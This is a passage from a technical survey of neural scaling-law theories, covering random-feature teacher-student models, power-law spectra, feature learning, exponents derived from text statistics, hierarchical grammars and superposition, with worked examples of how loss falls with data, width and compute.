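A tenfold increase in data removes 90% of the remaining gap on every task, so any difference in how much data tasks need to get equally close to their limits comes from the coefficient c_k. A task with a coefficient of 100 comes within 0.01 of its limit at 10,000 examples, while a task with a coefficient of 10,000 needs a million.

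These coefficients can in principle be calculated. In the height example, the coefficient is the variance of heights. For a network, c_k depends on how much the trained weights vary between data samples and how sensitive task k is to that variation. Bahri and colleagues derived an explicit expression for the overall coefficient in linear models. A version for each task could predict the order in which abilities settle, which researchers could check against measured losses. For width, the coefficients might differ in sign between tasks, since Andreassen and Dyer found that finite networks can be better or worse than infinite ones. Widening a model would then help with some tasks and hurt others, at the same rate.

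The coefficients still determine only how quickly a model approaches its limit. Whether a model of that size can perform task k at all depends on L_k(∞), which the variance argument takes as given. If the limiting network cannot multiply, more data only bring the model closer to that network. The expansion is also valid only near the limit, where every change is small, so it cannot describe an ability that appears suddenly. To predict L_k(∞), a theory would have to explain how the limit changes as the bottleneck resource grows. This is resolution-limited scaling, which requires dimensions and coefficients for each task, as in the manifold theory.

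## Random-feature models that can be solved exactly

Random-feature models are linear in fixed random features. For these models, a formula also gives the limiting loss, which the variance argument does not determine. Their expected loss depends on the data mainly through the spectrum, which is the list of variances along the independent directions of the features.

A very wide neural network can behave like such a model. If training barely moves the weights, the output is approximately its starting value plus the sum, over all parameters, of the change in each parameter times the derivative of the output with respect to it. The derivatives act as fixed features, and training only sets their coefficients. Researchers call this lazy training. It is a strong simplification, but Atanasov and colleagues point out that most solvable models of neural networks are linear in their trainable weights.

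### A teacher and a student

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* uses two models, a teacher and a student. The teacher generates the correct answers as a weighted sum of a very large pool of features. The student is also a weighted sum, but it has only N features, each a fixed mixture of the teacher's. Training sets the student's N weights by minimizing the squared error on D examples. The student's loss comes from the parts of the teacher that N features cannot express or that D examples do not determine.

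Features are usually correlated. For example, neighboring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness. A change of coordinates turns the features into uncorrelated combinations called modes. The eigenvalue λ_i is the variance of mode i across the data, and the modes are numbered from largest variance to smallest. In a set of photographs, overall brightness might be an early mode and a faint texture a late one.

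### From the spectrum to the exponent

Suppose that the eigenvalues follow a power law, λ_i = i^(−(1+a)), and that the square of the teacher's weight on each mode averages 1. Mode i then contributes λ_i to the variance of the correct answers. If a student with N features and unlimited data learned the first N modes perfectly and the others not at all, its loss would be the variance of all the unlearned modes:

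L(N) = λ_(N+1) + λ_(N+2) + … ≈ N^(−a)/a

The scaling exponent is therefore a, which is the spectrum's exponent minus one. For a = 0.5, the total variance of all modes is about 2.6. Learning 100 modes leaves a variance of about 0.2 unlearned, and learning 10,000 leaves about 0.02, so a hundredfold increase in features cuts the loss tenfold.

The same sum gives the loss when data is the limit. D examples span at most D independent directions, so a student with plenty of features can learn roughly D modes, and its loss falls as D^(−a).

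A student whose features are random mixtures does not learn exactly the first N modes, but Bahri and colleagues derived the same exponents without assuming a sharp cutoff. They also applied random networks to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and estimated the value of a from the spectrum of the features. The exponents for data and model size both agreed with this value.

### How the manifold limits the spectrum

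The dimension d of the data manifold limits how slowly the eigenvalues can fall. This limit comes from the kernel, a function that measures how similar the features of two inputs are. The modes are the kernel's eigenfunctions, and a smooth kernel cannot have much variance in modes that oscillate rapidly.

On a d-dimensional torus, for example, the modes are waves. About m^d of them have frequencies up to m, so mode i has a frequency of about i^(1/d). If the kernel has s continuous derivatives, the eigenvalue at frequency m is at most of order m^(−(d+s)). Substituting i^(1/d) for m gives the bound

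λ_i ≲ i^(−(1+s/d))

The exponent a is therefore at least s/d, and Bahri and colleagues expect it to equal s/d for generic kernels. With s = 4, this gives the same 4/d as the cell-cutting argument. In high dimensions there are so many waves of similar frequency that the eigenvalues fall slowly, and so does the loss.

### Power laws in images and text

The derivation requires a spectrum that follows a power law over a long range. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) found such spectra in CIFAR-10 photographs and in Wikipedia text converted to vectors with GPT-2's embedding. Both spectra were close to a power law for a few orders of magnitude, starting at about the tenth eigenvalue.

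The spectrum of the raw inputs is finite, however. A linear model of CIFAR-10 pixels has at most 3,072 modes to learn, one for each number in an image. Multiplying the pixels by a larger random matrix adds only zero eigenvalues, because the new features are linear combinations of the old ones. When Maloney and colleagues also applied a ReLU to each result, using 15,000 images, the power law grew longer as they added features, until the number of images limited it. The ReLU also made the exponent slightly smaller, which in this theory means slower improvement. They conjecture that better architectures are better at preserving the power law.

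The solvable model replaces the nonlinear map, which is hard to analyze, with a linear one. The data have a power-law spectrum in a latent space of M dimensions, where M is much larger than N and D. The teacher uses all M latent features, and the student receives N random linear mixtures of them. The model reproduces the behavior observed with ReLU features because the smaller of N and D again determines where the power law stops.

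### Scaling data and features together

Maloney and colleagues solved this model for any N and D below M. The solution without regularization has a spike at N = D, where the student fits the training examples exactly but with wildly wrong weights. A penalty on large weights, tuned to give the best test loss, removes the spike. A simple formula then fits their simulations:

L(N, D) = L₀ (1/N + 1/D)^a

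N and D affect the loss in the same way, and the smaller of the two has the larger effect. If a = 0.5 and N = D = 10,000, the loss is 0.0141 L₀. Multiplying N alone by 100 lowers the loss by 29%, to 0.0101 L₀, and no further increase in N can bring it below 0.01 L₀. Multiplying both N and D by ten instead lowers it by 68%, to 0.0045 L₀.

Maloney and colleagues advise increasing features and examples in proportion, because each new example carries information about one more mode and the student needs one more feature to represent it. Hoffmann and colleagues found the same rule by experiment. But the model also requires equal exponents for size and data, which the experiments of Barkeshli and colleagues contradict. Maloney and colleagues warn that their result may not carry over to networks that learn their own features.

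### Where the power law ends

If only one of N and D exceeds the latent dimension M, the other still limits the loss. Once both exceed M, the student can recover the whole teacher, and the loss drops to zero. If the training answers contain independent random noise, the loss instead falls as 1/D, whatever the spectrum. For a below 1, that is faster than the original power law.

Maloney and colleagues saw no sign of this change in published results for language models. They suggest estimating M for text from how the curve should bend just before it reaches M.

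The latent dimension is not the dimension of the manifold. In their simulated data, the distance to the nearest neighbor shrank as D^(−a/12), so the neighbor-based dimension d was about 12/a, and changing M did not affect d. The manifold theory's inequality α ≥ 4/d holds here, but 4/d would underestimate α by a factor of three.

An experiment by Maloney and colleagues shows that the spectrum alone does not predict the loss, because additional modes help only if the target has components along them. They generated artificial inputs with 784 components, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and passed them through a wide random ReLU layer. The power law in the spectrum extended well beyond 784 modes, but the loss stopped improving at about 784 training examples. The artificial targets depended on latent features that the 784 components had lost, so the additional modes did not help predict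 them. When they trained the same kind of model to tell sevens from nines in MNIST, the loss kept falling past about 784 examples.

### Adding training time

All these formulas assume that training runs to convergence. The dynamical model of Bordelon and colleagues describes the student during gradient descent. With plenty of data and features, the error in mode i shrinks as e^(−λ_i t), so learning the mode takes a time of about 1/λ_i.

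The exponent for training time therefore depends on two properties that the earlier derivation combined. Let the eigenvalues fall as i^(−b), and let the target's variance in mode i fall as i^(−(1+a)). If the teacher's weights have the same typical size in every mode, b equals 1 + a, but in general the two are independent. By time t the student has learned about t^(1/b) modes, and the variance of the rest is proportional to

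(t^(1/b))^(−a) = t^(−a/b)

With a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, the first 100 modes take about 1,000 units of time to learn, and the first 10,000 take about a million. Reducing the loss from 0.2 to 0.02 therefore takes 1,000 times as much training, compared with 100 times as many features. The exponent for time is 1/3, while the exponents for size and data remain 1/2.

Compute C is proportional to N times t. To use compute efficiently, N^(−a) and t^(−a/b) should shrink at the same rate, so N grows as C^(1/(1+b)) and the loss falls as C^(−a/(1+b)). In the example, N grows as C^0.4, training time grows as C^0.6, and the loss falls as C^(−0.2). Training time therefore grows faster than N, and Bordelon and colleagues compare this imbalance to the smaller one in the Chinchilla fits.

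Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, showed that this exponent for compute applies only to some targets. They trained a similar student on fresh examples at every step, and included two effects that the simple balance leaves out. Random features smear the leading modes over many directions, some of which train slowly, and the random choice of examples adds noise to each step. Which effect matters depends on a and b. For b above 1, their results amount to three cases:

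| Target | Condition | Loss falls as C to the power | Best model size grows as C to the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | a < b | −a/(1+b) | 1/(1+b) |
| Easy | b < a < 2b − 1 | −a/(1+a) | (1+a−b)/(1+a) |
| Very easy | a > 2b − 1 | −(1 − 1/(2b)) | 1/2 |

In the last case the noise from random examples dominates, and the exponent no longer depends on a. The best model size also grows as C^0.5 in two of the four remaining regions, where b is below 1. Paquette and colleagues see this as theoretical support for the Chinchilla rule. But they also found that the exponents were still changing at the largest sizes they could reach in a day on one A100 GPU. A straight line fitted to a limited range of models can therefore give the wrong exponent even when the theory is exact. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* is a more recent paper on the same type of model.

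### Networks that change their features

Bordelon and colleagues also tested the dynamical model on a convolutional network that classified images from an enlarged version of CIFAR-10 as animate or inanimate. The features of the untrained network gave b = 2.0 and a = 0.15, so the predicted exponent for compute was 0.15/3 = 0.05. Lazily trained networks matched this prediction. Networks trained in the ordinary way improved much faster, and their features kept changing throughout training.

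Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, built a solvable model of this faster improvement. The student is a two-layer linear network that can strengthen or weaken its initial features during training. For hard targets (a < b), the weights keep growing as long as error remains, and larger weights speed up the learning of every remaining mode.

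The new exponent follows from a consistency condition. Write β for a/b, the exponent for time with fixed features, and χ for the exponent with learned features. If the loss falls as t^(−χ), the kernel grows as t^(1−χ). Training for a time t then achieves as much as t^(2−χ) units of time with fixed features, so the loss must fall as t^(−β(2−χ)). The two expressions agree only if

χ = β(2 − χ), which gives χ = 2β/(1 + β)

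When β is small, the exponent for time nearly doubles. When β is 1 or more, the kernel does not keep growing and the exponent stays at β, although the coefficient can improve. The running example, with β = 1/3, is a hard target:

| Exponent for a = 0.5, b = 1.5 | Fixed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Training time | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Compute | 0.20 | 0.25 |

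The exponent for size does not change because the student can only reweight its N initial features. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan imposed this restriction deliberately. Without it, a student with a single feature could learn the whole target, and model size would not matter. The model therefore cannot show whether feature learning improves the size exponent of a real network.

The predictions for training time were accurate when ordinary nonlinear networks learned functions on a circle or classified an enlarged MNIST. On an enlarged CIFAR-10, the loss followed the predicted exponent at first and then fell faster. The theory uses squared error and plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas language models use cross-entropy and adaptive optimizers.

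### Targets that share a loss curve

Maloney et al. and Bahri et al. draw the teacher's weights at random, independently and with equal variance, and then average the loss over all the teachers this could produce. The result describes no particular task, and a student that can add would have the same expected loss as one that can translate. We therefore can't use the expected loss to determine which skills a student of a given size has.

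The other three models keep the target fixed, so they don't have this limitation in the same form. But the target affects their exponents only through the rate at which its variance falls from mode to mode. Reversing the sign of the teacher's weight on every second mode produces a different function with the same loss curve. For very easy targets, the compute exponent doesn't depend even on that rate. Atanasov and colleagues also extended Maloney's averaged results to more general targets, but the scaling exponent again depends on the target only through one or two numbers.

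These models predict the order of learning more definitely than the manifold theory does. The student learns the modes with the largest eigenvalues first, which follows from the same assumptions that give the exponent. To predict the order in which abilities appear, however, a tester would also need to know which modes each ability depends on.

Each mode improves gradually. Under gradient descent with unlimited data and features, the squared error in a mode falls as e^(−2λ_i t). For every mode, including those learned late, going from 90% of the initial error to 10% therefore takes a 22-fold increase in training time.

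### Learning curves for single modes

The average over teachers is not essential to the mathematics. The equations of Maloney and colleagues also contain a learning curve for each mode. With unlimited data and M much larger than N, a student with N random features learns the following share of the variance in mode i:

share learned = r/(1 + r), where r = (N/i)^(1+a)/k

The constant k depends only on a and is about 3.76 for a = 0.5. In that case the shares are:

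| Features N | Mode 10 | Mode 100 | Mode 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% | 21% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 89% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 99.6% | 89% |

Every mode has the same learning curve, shifted along the logarithmic size axis. Going from 10% to 90% learned takes a 19-fold increase in N. Adding up the unlearned shares gives a loss of 3.76/N^0.5, or 0.38 for 100 features. The sharp cutoff has the right exponent, but it gave a loss of 0.2 for 100 features, so its coefficient is too low by almost half.

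These curves can be used to forecast the loss on a specific task without fitting a loss curve. For example, a student with 1,000 features has 0.4% of the error left on a target that lies entirely in mode 10, and 79% on a target that lies entirely in mode 1,000. For a target spread over many modes, the forecast is the average of their curves, weighted by the target's variance in each mode.

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) had already computed such errors mode by mode for kernel regression. Bordelon and colleagues measure how well a task suits a kernel by C(k), the share of the target's variance in the top k modes, a quantity from Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021). When C(k) rises quickly, the task is well aligned with the kernel and the student learns it early. In the task with animate and inanimate objects, the unexplained share 1 − C(k) fell only as k^(−0.15), so learning a hundred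 times as many modes halved it.

Computing C(k) for several tasks would rank them without any new assumption about how the student learns. It would also separate a task's exponent, which depends on the late modes, from how much of the task a small student can do, which depends on the early modes. Coarse and fine labels might have different shares in the early modes but similar tails, which could explain why merging the classes of CIFAR-100 changed performance but not the exponent for data. Measuring C(k) for both sets of labels would test this.

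### From modes to abilities

An eigenfunction is a pattern over the whole distribution of inputs, and it need not correspond to anything a tester would call a skill. On a circle, the eigenfunctions are waves that run all the way around, and a function confined to a short arc is a sum of many of them. The ability to close brackets in code is similarly confined, because it matters at only a small fraction of positions in text. It would therefore probably draw on many eigenfunctions with very different eigenvalues. Its learning curve would then be an average of many gradual curves and could be more gradual than any of them. The eigenfunctions also depend on the mixture of data, so adding more code to the training text would change them and the decomposition of every task.

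In their dynamical paper, Bordelon and colleagues contrast their theory, which concerns spectral components of the data, with theories in which a model acquires a discrete collection of skills.

The more serious obstacle for language models is that their features change during training. With fixed features and plentiful data, learning one mode doesn't affect how quickly the student learns another, so a task's forecast is a simple weighted average. The modes do affect each other in the solvable model of feature learning, where error in the slow modes makes the kernel grow, which speeds up learning of every mode. Real networks can also build features that their initial kernel lacks. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan mention earlier work on targets with a staircase structure, in which learning a simple component makes a more complex one easier to learn. The order of learning then depends on how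 the components are related as well as on their eigenvalues.

A kernel measured before training would therefore give unreliable forecasts for a language model. Measuring the kernel after training would capture the learned features, but by then testers could examine the model's abilities directly. To forecast a much larger model's abilities before training it, researchers would need a kernel from a small trained model that also describes the larger model's features.

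## Exponents predicted from the statistics of text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of changing features by starting from the text instead of a kernel. They calculate the data exponent from two measured statistics of the text, with no free parameters. The theory applies when the amount of data limits performance and does not predict the effect of model size.

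### Entropy and correlations

One statistic describes how much easier the next token is to predict when more of the preceding text is visible. Let H_n be the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it. This is the lowest average loss that any model could reach with a context of n tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it approaches its limit as a power law:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

If γ is 0.325, doubling the context removes about 20% of the remaining gap. The assumption is a version of a hypothesis Wolfgang Hilberg proposed in 1990. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives a scaling law from the same hypothesis and traces the hypothesis to how vocabulary grows with text length.

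The other statistic describes how strongly two tokens are related when they are n places apart. For tokens a and b, it compares how often b follows a at that distance with how often this would happen by chance:

C_ab(n) = P(a, then b after n places) − P(a)P(b)

These numbers form a table with one entry for each pair of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues summarize the table by its largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern in it, and assume that this value falls as n^(−β).

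### The usable context

A model has to learn these correlations from a finite sample. In a dataset of D tokens, the observed frequency of a pair differs from its true probability by a random amount of order 1/√D. A correlation weaker than this noise is undetectable. The strongest correlation at distance n therefore becomes detectable when, up to a constant,

n^(−β) > D^(−1/2), or D > n^(2β)

Solving for n gives the longest distance over which a model can learn from D tokens, its usable context:

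n*(D) ∝ D^(1/(2β))

With β = 0.88, a correlation over ten times the distance is 7.6 times weaker, so detecting it takes about 58 times as much data (7.6²). Ten times as much data makes the usable context 3.7 times longer.

If the model predicts as well as possible from its usable context and ignores everything earlier, its loss is the entropy at n*. The reducible loss is then

L(D) − H_∞ ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

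The data exponent is therefore γ/(2β). It is large when context quickly makes the next token predictable and when correlations fade slowly with distance.

### Predicted and measured exponents

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). They obtained β by counting pairs of tokens. Counting doesn't work for γ because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with n, so they trained models on more and more text until the loss at short contexts stopped changing, then fitted γ to those losses. The curves were consistent across architectures, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. This supports treating γ as a property of the text, although the WikiText value comes from only three context lengths.

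They then compared the predicted exponent with the loss curves of GPT-2-style transformers. They checked that larger models did no better, to make sure that the amount of data was what limited performance.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
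| Measured exponent, first 5 training-set sizes | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured exponent, all sizes (12 and 8) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The predicted and measured exponents agree well on WikiText, but the uncertainty in β makes that test less strict. On TinyStories, the measured exponent drifted down as the fit included larger training sets, and the full range only just overlaps the prediction. LLaMA-style models trained on TinyStories also had loss curves compatible with 0.185.

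The fits of γ and of the loss curves both omit the floor H_∞. They can still be compared with each other, because both describe the slope of the total loss over the measured range. But because of this omission, 0.185 and 0.141 are not directly comparable with the Chinchilla data exponents, or with the exponent of one third that Liu and Gore expect for any text.

### One curve for every context length

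Measuring the loss exponent tests only the ratio of γ to β. To test the two values separately, Cagnetta and colleagues measured L_n(D), the loss on tokens with exactly n tokens of context. According to the theory, n^γ L_n(D) should depend only on D/n^(2β). For TinyStories, multiplying D by 3.4 and lowering the loss by 20% should therefore turn the curve for 10 tokens of context into the curve for 20.

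After this rescaling, the curves for GPT-2-style models fell approximately onto a single curve on both datasets. Values of β outside its error range made the match visibly worse.

The exception was the LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves matched best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. Cagnetta and colleagues leave this unexplained but note that the overall loss exponent still agreed with the prediction. The discrepancy does matter for predicting when a model can use longer dependencies. With β = 0.65, a model would need 20 times as much data to use dependencies ten times longer, compared with 58 times as much at β = 0.88.

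### Fast learning within the usable context

The derivation assumes that once a model can use context at a given distance, it soon uses it well. Suppose that, once D passes the threshold for distance n, the error in using tokens at that distance falls as D^(−δ). Summing these errors over the usable context gives an overall data exponent equal to the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). If δ is smaller, the model extends its context faster than it learns to use it, and the statistics of the text no longer determine the exponent.

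To test this assumption, Cagnetta and colleagues looked at contexts of up to 12 tokens in a GPT-2-style model trained on TinyStories. They used only training sets at least ten times larger than the threshold for each context length, so that any further improvement came from better use of the same context. The loss approached its limit with an exponent above 0.185 in every case. The test somewhat favors the assumption, because these fits include a floor, which raises the fitted exponent, and the fits that gave 0.185 do not.

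Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which need far too much data to learn from long contexts. The formula therefore shouldn't apply to the random-feature models.

### Beyond a few tens of tokens

Even with the largest training sets, the usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Current models have context windows of more than 100,000 tokens. At β = 0.88, extending the usable context from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about 1.6 million times as much data. There is little reason to trust the formula that far, since the correlations in WikiText already depart from a single power law at about 32 tokens.

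Evidence supports the entropy law at longer distances. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, used Llama and Qwen models to measure how much each doubling of the context reduces the loss. This reduction doesn't depend on the floor. In books and scientific papers, it fell as a power law over three orders of magnitude, with exponents between 0.27 and 0.38, close to the two values of γ. But the exponent depended on the model used to measure it. For books, it was 0.29 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.36 with a 70-billion-parameter one.

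This law does not hold for all text. In code, the gain from each doubling of context stayed roughly flat up to about a kilobyte, then fell. In mathematical proofs written in Lean, it peaked at a few hundred bytes. No single γ describes either kind of text, so the formula cannot predict a single exponent for either. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) adds that estimates of entropy converge very slowly, so even an apparent power law may be an effect of limited data.

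### The random hierarchy model

The idea of a data threshold for each distance comes from work on a synthetic grammar. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, which builds a string from the top down. It starts with one symbol, replaces it with a group of s symbols from the level below using one of m equally likely rules, and then replaces each of those symbols in the same way. With s = 2 and three levels, the result is a string of eight tokens. The rules are chosen at random and then fixed, and no two symbols can produce the same group. The m groups that one symbol can produce therefore act like synonyms.

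In the original task, a network had to predict the top symbol from the finished string. Deep networks needed about n_c m^L examples, where n_c is the number of possible top symbols and L is the number of levels. They learned all the levels at this same training set size.

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, trained networks to predict the last token instead, which produced a separate threshold for each level. Two tokens are strongly correlated if they come from the same symbol one level up, and more weakly if their nearest common ancestor is higher. Comparing these correlations with the sampling noise gives a threshold for level ℓ of

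D_ℓ ≈ v m^(2ℓ−1)/(1 − f), with f = m/v^(s−1)

where D counts strings, v is the number of symbols at each level, and f is the share of all possible groups that the grammar allows. With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, the thresholds for the first three levels are about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million strings.

The loss of transformers trained on this grammar fell in steps near these thresholds. At higher levels, each step takes m² = 64 times as much data as the one before and leaves a fraction f = 1/4 of the reducible loss. A power law through the steps therefore has an exponent of ln 4/ln 64, or one third. The general formula, γ/(2β), gives the same exponent, because each doubling of distance makes correlations 8 times weaker (β = 3) and the remaining entropy gap 4 times smaller (γ = 2). With m = 11 instead of 8, the exponent would be 0.22.

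Cagnetta and Wyart also checked what convolutional networks had learned at each threshold. They changed part of a string by either replacing a hidden symbol or keeping the symbol and choosing another of its synonyms. Once the training set passed the threshold for a level, the deeper layers responded to a change of symbol at that level but hardly at all to a change of synonym. In this grammar, recognizing the symbols of one level is a skill that researchers can test separately. The theory predicts how much data it takes to learn the skill and where it comes in the order of learning, and the skill appears fairly suddenly.

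They then conjectured that in real text, too, the context a model can use grows with the amount of training data. They trained small transformers on the characters of Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, using windows of different lengths. The loss leveled off once the training set was large enough to reveal correlations across the whole window, and the amount of data required grew with window length as predicted from β. But they still had to fit the loss exponent. The 2026 theory replaced this fit with a measurement of γ and did not require a synthetic grammar.

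Later work on the grammar shows that the exponent also depends on the architecture. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with convolutional networks whose layers matched the levels of the grammar. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so it can apply a rule learned at one position to all the others. Its thresholds grow by a factor of m per level instead of m². With v = 16 and m = 4, the predicted exponents were 0.5 for transformers and 1 for convolutional networks, and both matched the training curves. So γ/(2β) is not an upper limit for every architecture, and Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues suggest that another design might exceed it on natural language.

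### What the usable context implies about skills

For natural language, the theory partly predicts the order of learning. The assumptions that produce the exponent also imply that a model should learn to use short dependencies before long ones. If a model starts to use dependencies across 10 tokens after a billion tokens of training data, it should start to use those across 100 tokens after about 58 billion. The error range for β on TinyStories puts this factor of 58 between 44 and 76.

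But different skills can require the same length of context. Adding two three-digit numbers and naming the capital of France can both require fewer than ten tokens of context. The theory gives them the same threshold, although one requires a calculation and the other a memorized fact. So the theory can't identify which skills a model has after training on a given amount of data. At most, it can rule out skills that depend on text beyond the usable context.

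Some skills may have no threshold of this kind, because the theory assumes that models detect dependencies through correlations between pairs of tokens. If two numbers have random digits, their last digits together determine the last digit of the sum, but neither is correlated with it alone. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues tested an extreme case by changing their grammar to remove all correlations between small groups of tokens and the top symbol. Deep networks usually stayed near chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings.

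The theory also doesn't determine whether a skill appears suddenly. It assumes that the model starts to benefit from tokens at distance n once the amount of data passes the threshold, and that the remaining error eventually falls as a power law, but it doesn't derive the shape of the curve in between. The steps in the synthetic grammar depend on its rigid tree, in which many pairs of tokens have exactly the same correlation strength. Correlations in real text fade more smoothly, which would blur the steps.

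### A data threshold for each ability

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, show how the same argument can separate abilities that need equal amounts of context. They made some of the grammar's lowest-level rules much more common than others. The amount of data needed to learn each rule then depended on the level and was inversely proportional to the rule's frequency. Yet the exponent for next-token prediction stayed the same, so one could not tell from the slope of the loss curve which rules a model had learned.

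A similar calculation could apply to abilities in real text. Suppose that an ability matters at a fraction q of all positions, and that at those positions the correct token has a correlation of strength c with the context that the ability uses. A dataset of D tokens contains qD relevant examples, so the noise is of order 1/√(qD). Up to a constant, the threshold is

D ≈ 1/(q c²)

For example, if closing brackets matters at 1% of positions and the correlation c is 0.1, the threshold is about 10,000 tokens. An ability with the same correlation that matters at only 0.01% of positions would need about a million tokens. These estimates use the original theory's comparison of signal and noise, so they require no new principle of learning.

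But, as with a separate dimension for each task, researchers would have to identify the relevant positions and context in advance. For addition, they would have to measure how the answer depends on both numbers together, because its correlation with each one separately can be zero. They would also have to measure how quickly the model improves after each threshold, because the existing test of fast learning averages over all tokens with the same amount of context and could miss an ability that is rare and slow to learn. They could then train models on increasing amounts of text and check whether accuracy on each ability starts to rise in the predicted order.

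## Superposition and exponents that do not depend on the data

The theories so far derive the bottleneck resource's exponent from the data's dimension, its spectrum or the correlations between tokens. A newer group of theories derives it from the model instead. One of them is based on the model's limited space for representing features. A typical language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens but represents each as a vector with at most a few thousand dimensions, and it must fit many abstract concepts into the same space. These features therefore share dimensions and their vectors overlap, which researchers call superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that the errors from this overlap make the loss fall in inverse proportion to the model's width for a broad range of data.

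### Compressing sparse features

Liu, Liu and Gore adapted a toy model that researchers at Anthropic had published in 2022. Each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature, and most of them are zero. Feature i is present with probability p_i, in which case it has a random strength between 0 and 2. The model uses a weight matrix to compress the n numbers into m, and the same matrix to expand them back into n. It then adds a bias to each result and replaces negative values with zero. The loss is the squared difference between output and input. In the experiments, n was 1,000 or 10,240 and m ranged from 8 to 1,024.

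Each row of the matrix is the vector that represents one feature. A length near 1 means that the model keeps the feature, and a length near 0 means that it drops it. Weight decay, which normally shrinks weights during training, controls how many features the model keeps. With enough ordinary weight decay, the model is in weak superposition, where it keeps about m features whose vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Liu, Liu and Gore also used negative weight decay, which pushes every vector toward length 1. The model is then in strong superposition, where it keeps all n features and their vectors have to overlap. Adjusting weight decay therefore let them change the degree of superposition without changing the data.

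### Dropping the rare features

In the ideal weak case, the model reproduces the m most frequent features perfectly and ignores the rest. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features it ignores. If frequencies fall as i^(−a) with a above 1, this is

L ∝ p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + … ∝ m^(−(a−1))

Halving the loss takes four times the width when a = 1.5 and 32 times the width when a = 1.2. The loss is the same sum over unlearned components as in the random-feature models, with features in place of modes. It follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do, and the toy models with weak superposition behaved this way.

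### Packing every feature in

In the strong case, the errors come from interference. When only feature j is present, the output for feature i receives a signal proportional to the overlap (dot product) of their vectors, so the squared error is proportional to the squared overlap.

Geometry limits how small the overlaps can be. Take n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions and write all their overlaps in an n-by-n table. The diagonal entries are 1, so the eigenvalues of the table add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero, because the vectors have only m dimensions, so the squares of the eigenvalues add up to at least n²/m. That sum also equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table. Subtracting the n diagonal entries and dividing by the n(n − 1) others gives

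average squared overlap ≥ (n − m)/(m(n − 1)) ≈ 1/m when n is much larger than m

For 1,000 features, the bound is 0.019 in 50 dimensions and 0.009 in 100. Doubling the width halves the interference, and the calculation does not use the features' frequencies. If the model packs its vectors about as well as the bound allows, the loss falls as 1/m.

The toy models came close to this. With 10,240 features and strong superposition, the fitted exponent was 1.01 when feature frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 when they fell as a power law and 0.89 when they fell linearly. Increasing the number of features present at once raised the loss proportionally but did not change the exponent.

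Very steep frequencies are an exception. At most m(m+1)/2 vectors can all have the same small overlap with one another. In the trained models, roughly the m²/2 most frequent features had vectors longer than 1 and overlaps near the bound, while rarer features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps. If the rare features dominate the loss, the exponent is 2(a − 1), because their total frequency is the sum of the tail beyond m²/2. The measured exponents followed a simple rule:

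exponent ≈ the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1)

The data therefore begin to matter when a exceeds 1.5. The paper reports this rule as an observation and does not derive it. The rule is surprising because a sum of two power laws with fixed coefficients eventually follows the slower one, which would give the smaller exponent. The paper suggests that training shifts errors between frequent and rare features so that the loss follows the faster decline. In models wide enough for m²/2 to exceed n, the exponent stayed near 1 for a below 1.5 and rose more slowly than 2(a − 1) for a above 1.5.

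### Four families of language models

To compare the toy model with language models, Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features. They examined the output matrix, which has one vector per token, in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. No token's vector had length zero, so the models represent every token. Token frequencies fell with an exponent a near 1, for which the toy model predicts a loss of 1/m. The average squared overlap between vectors fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were noisy. This is weak evidence of efficient packing, since random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m.

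They then measured each model's loss on four text collections and fitted

L = C/m^α + a separate limit for each family and collection

The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grew as m^2.52, and multiplying 2.52 by the refitted size exponent of 0.35 gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

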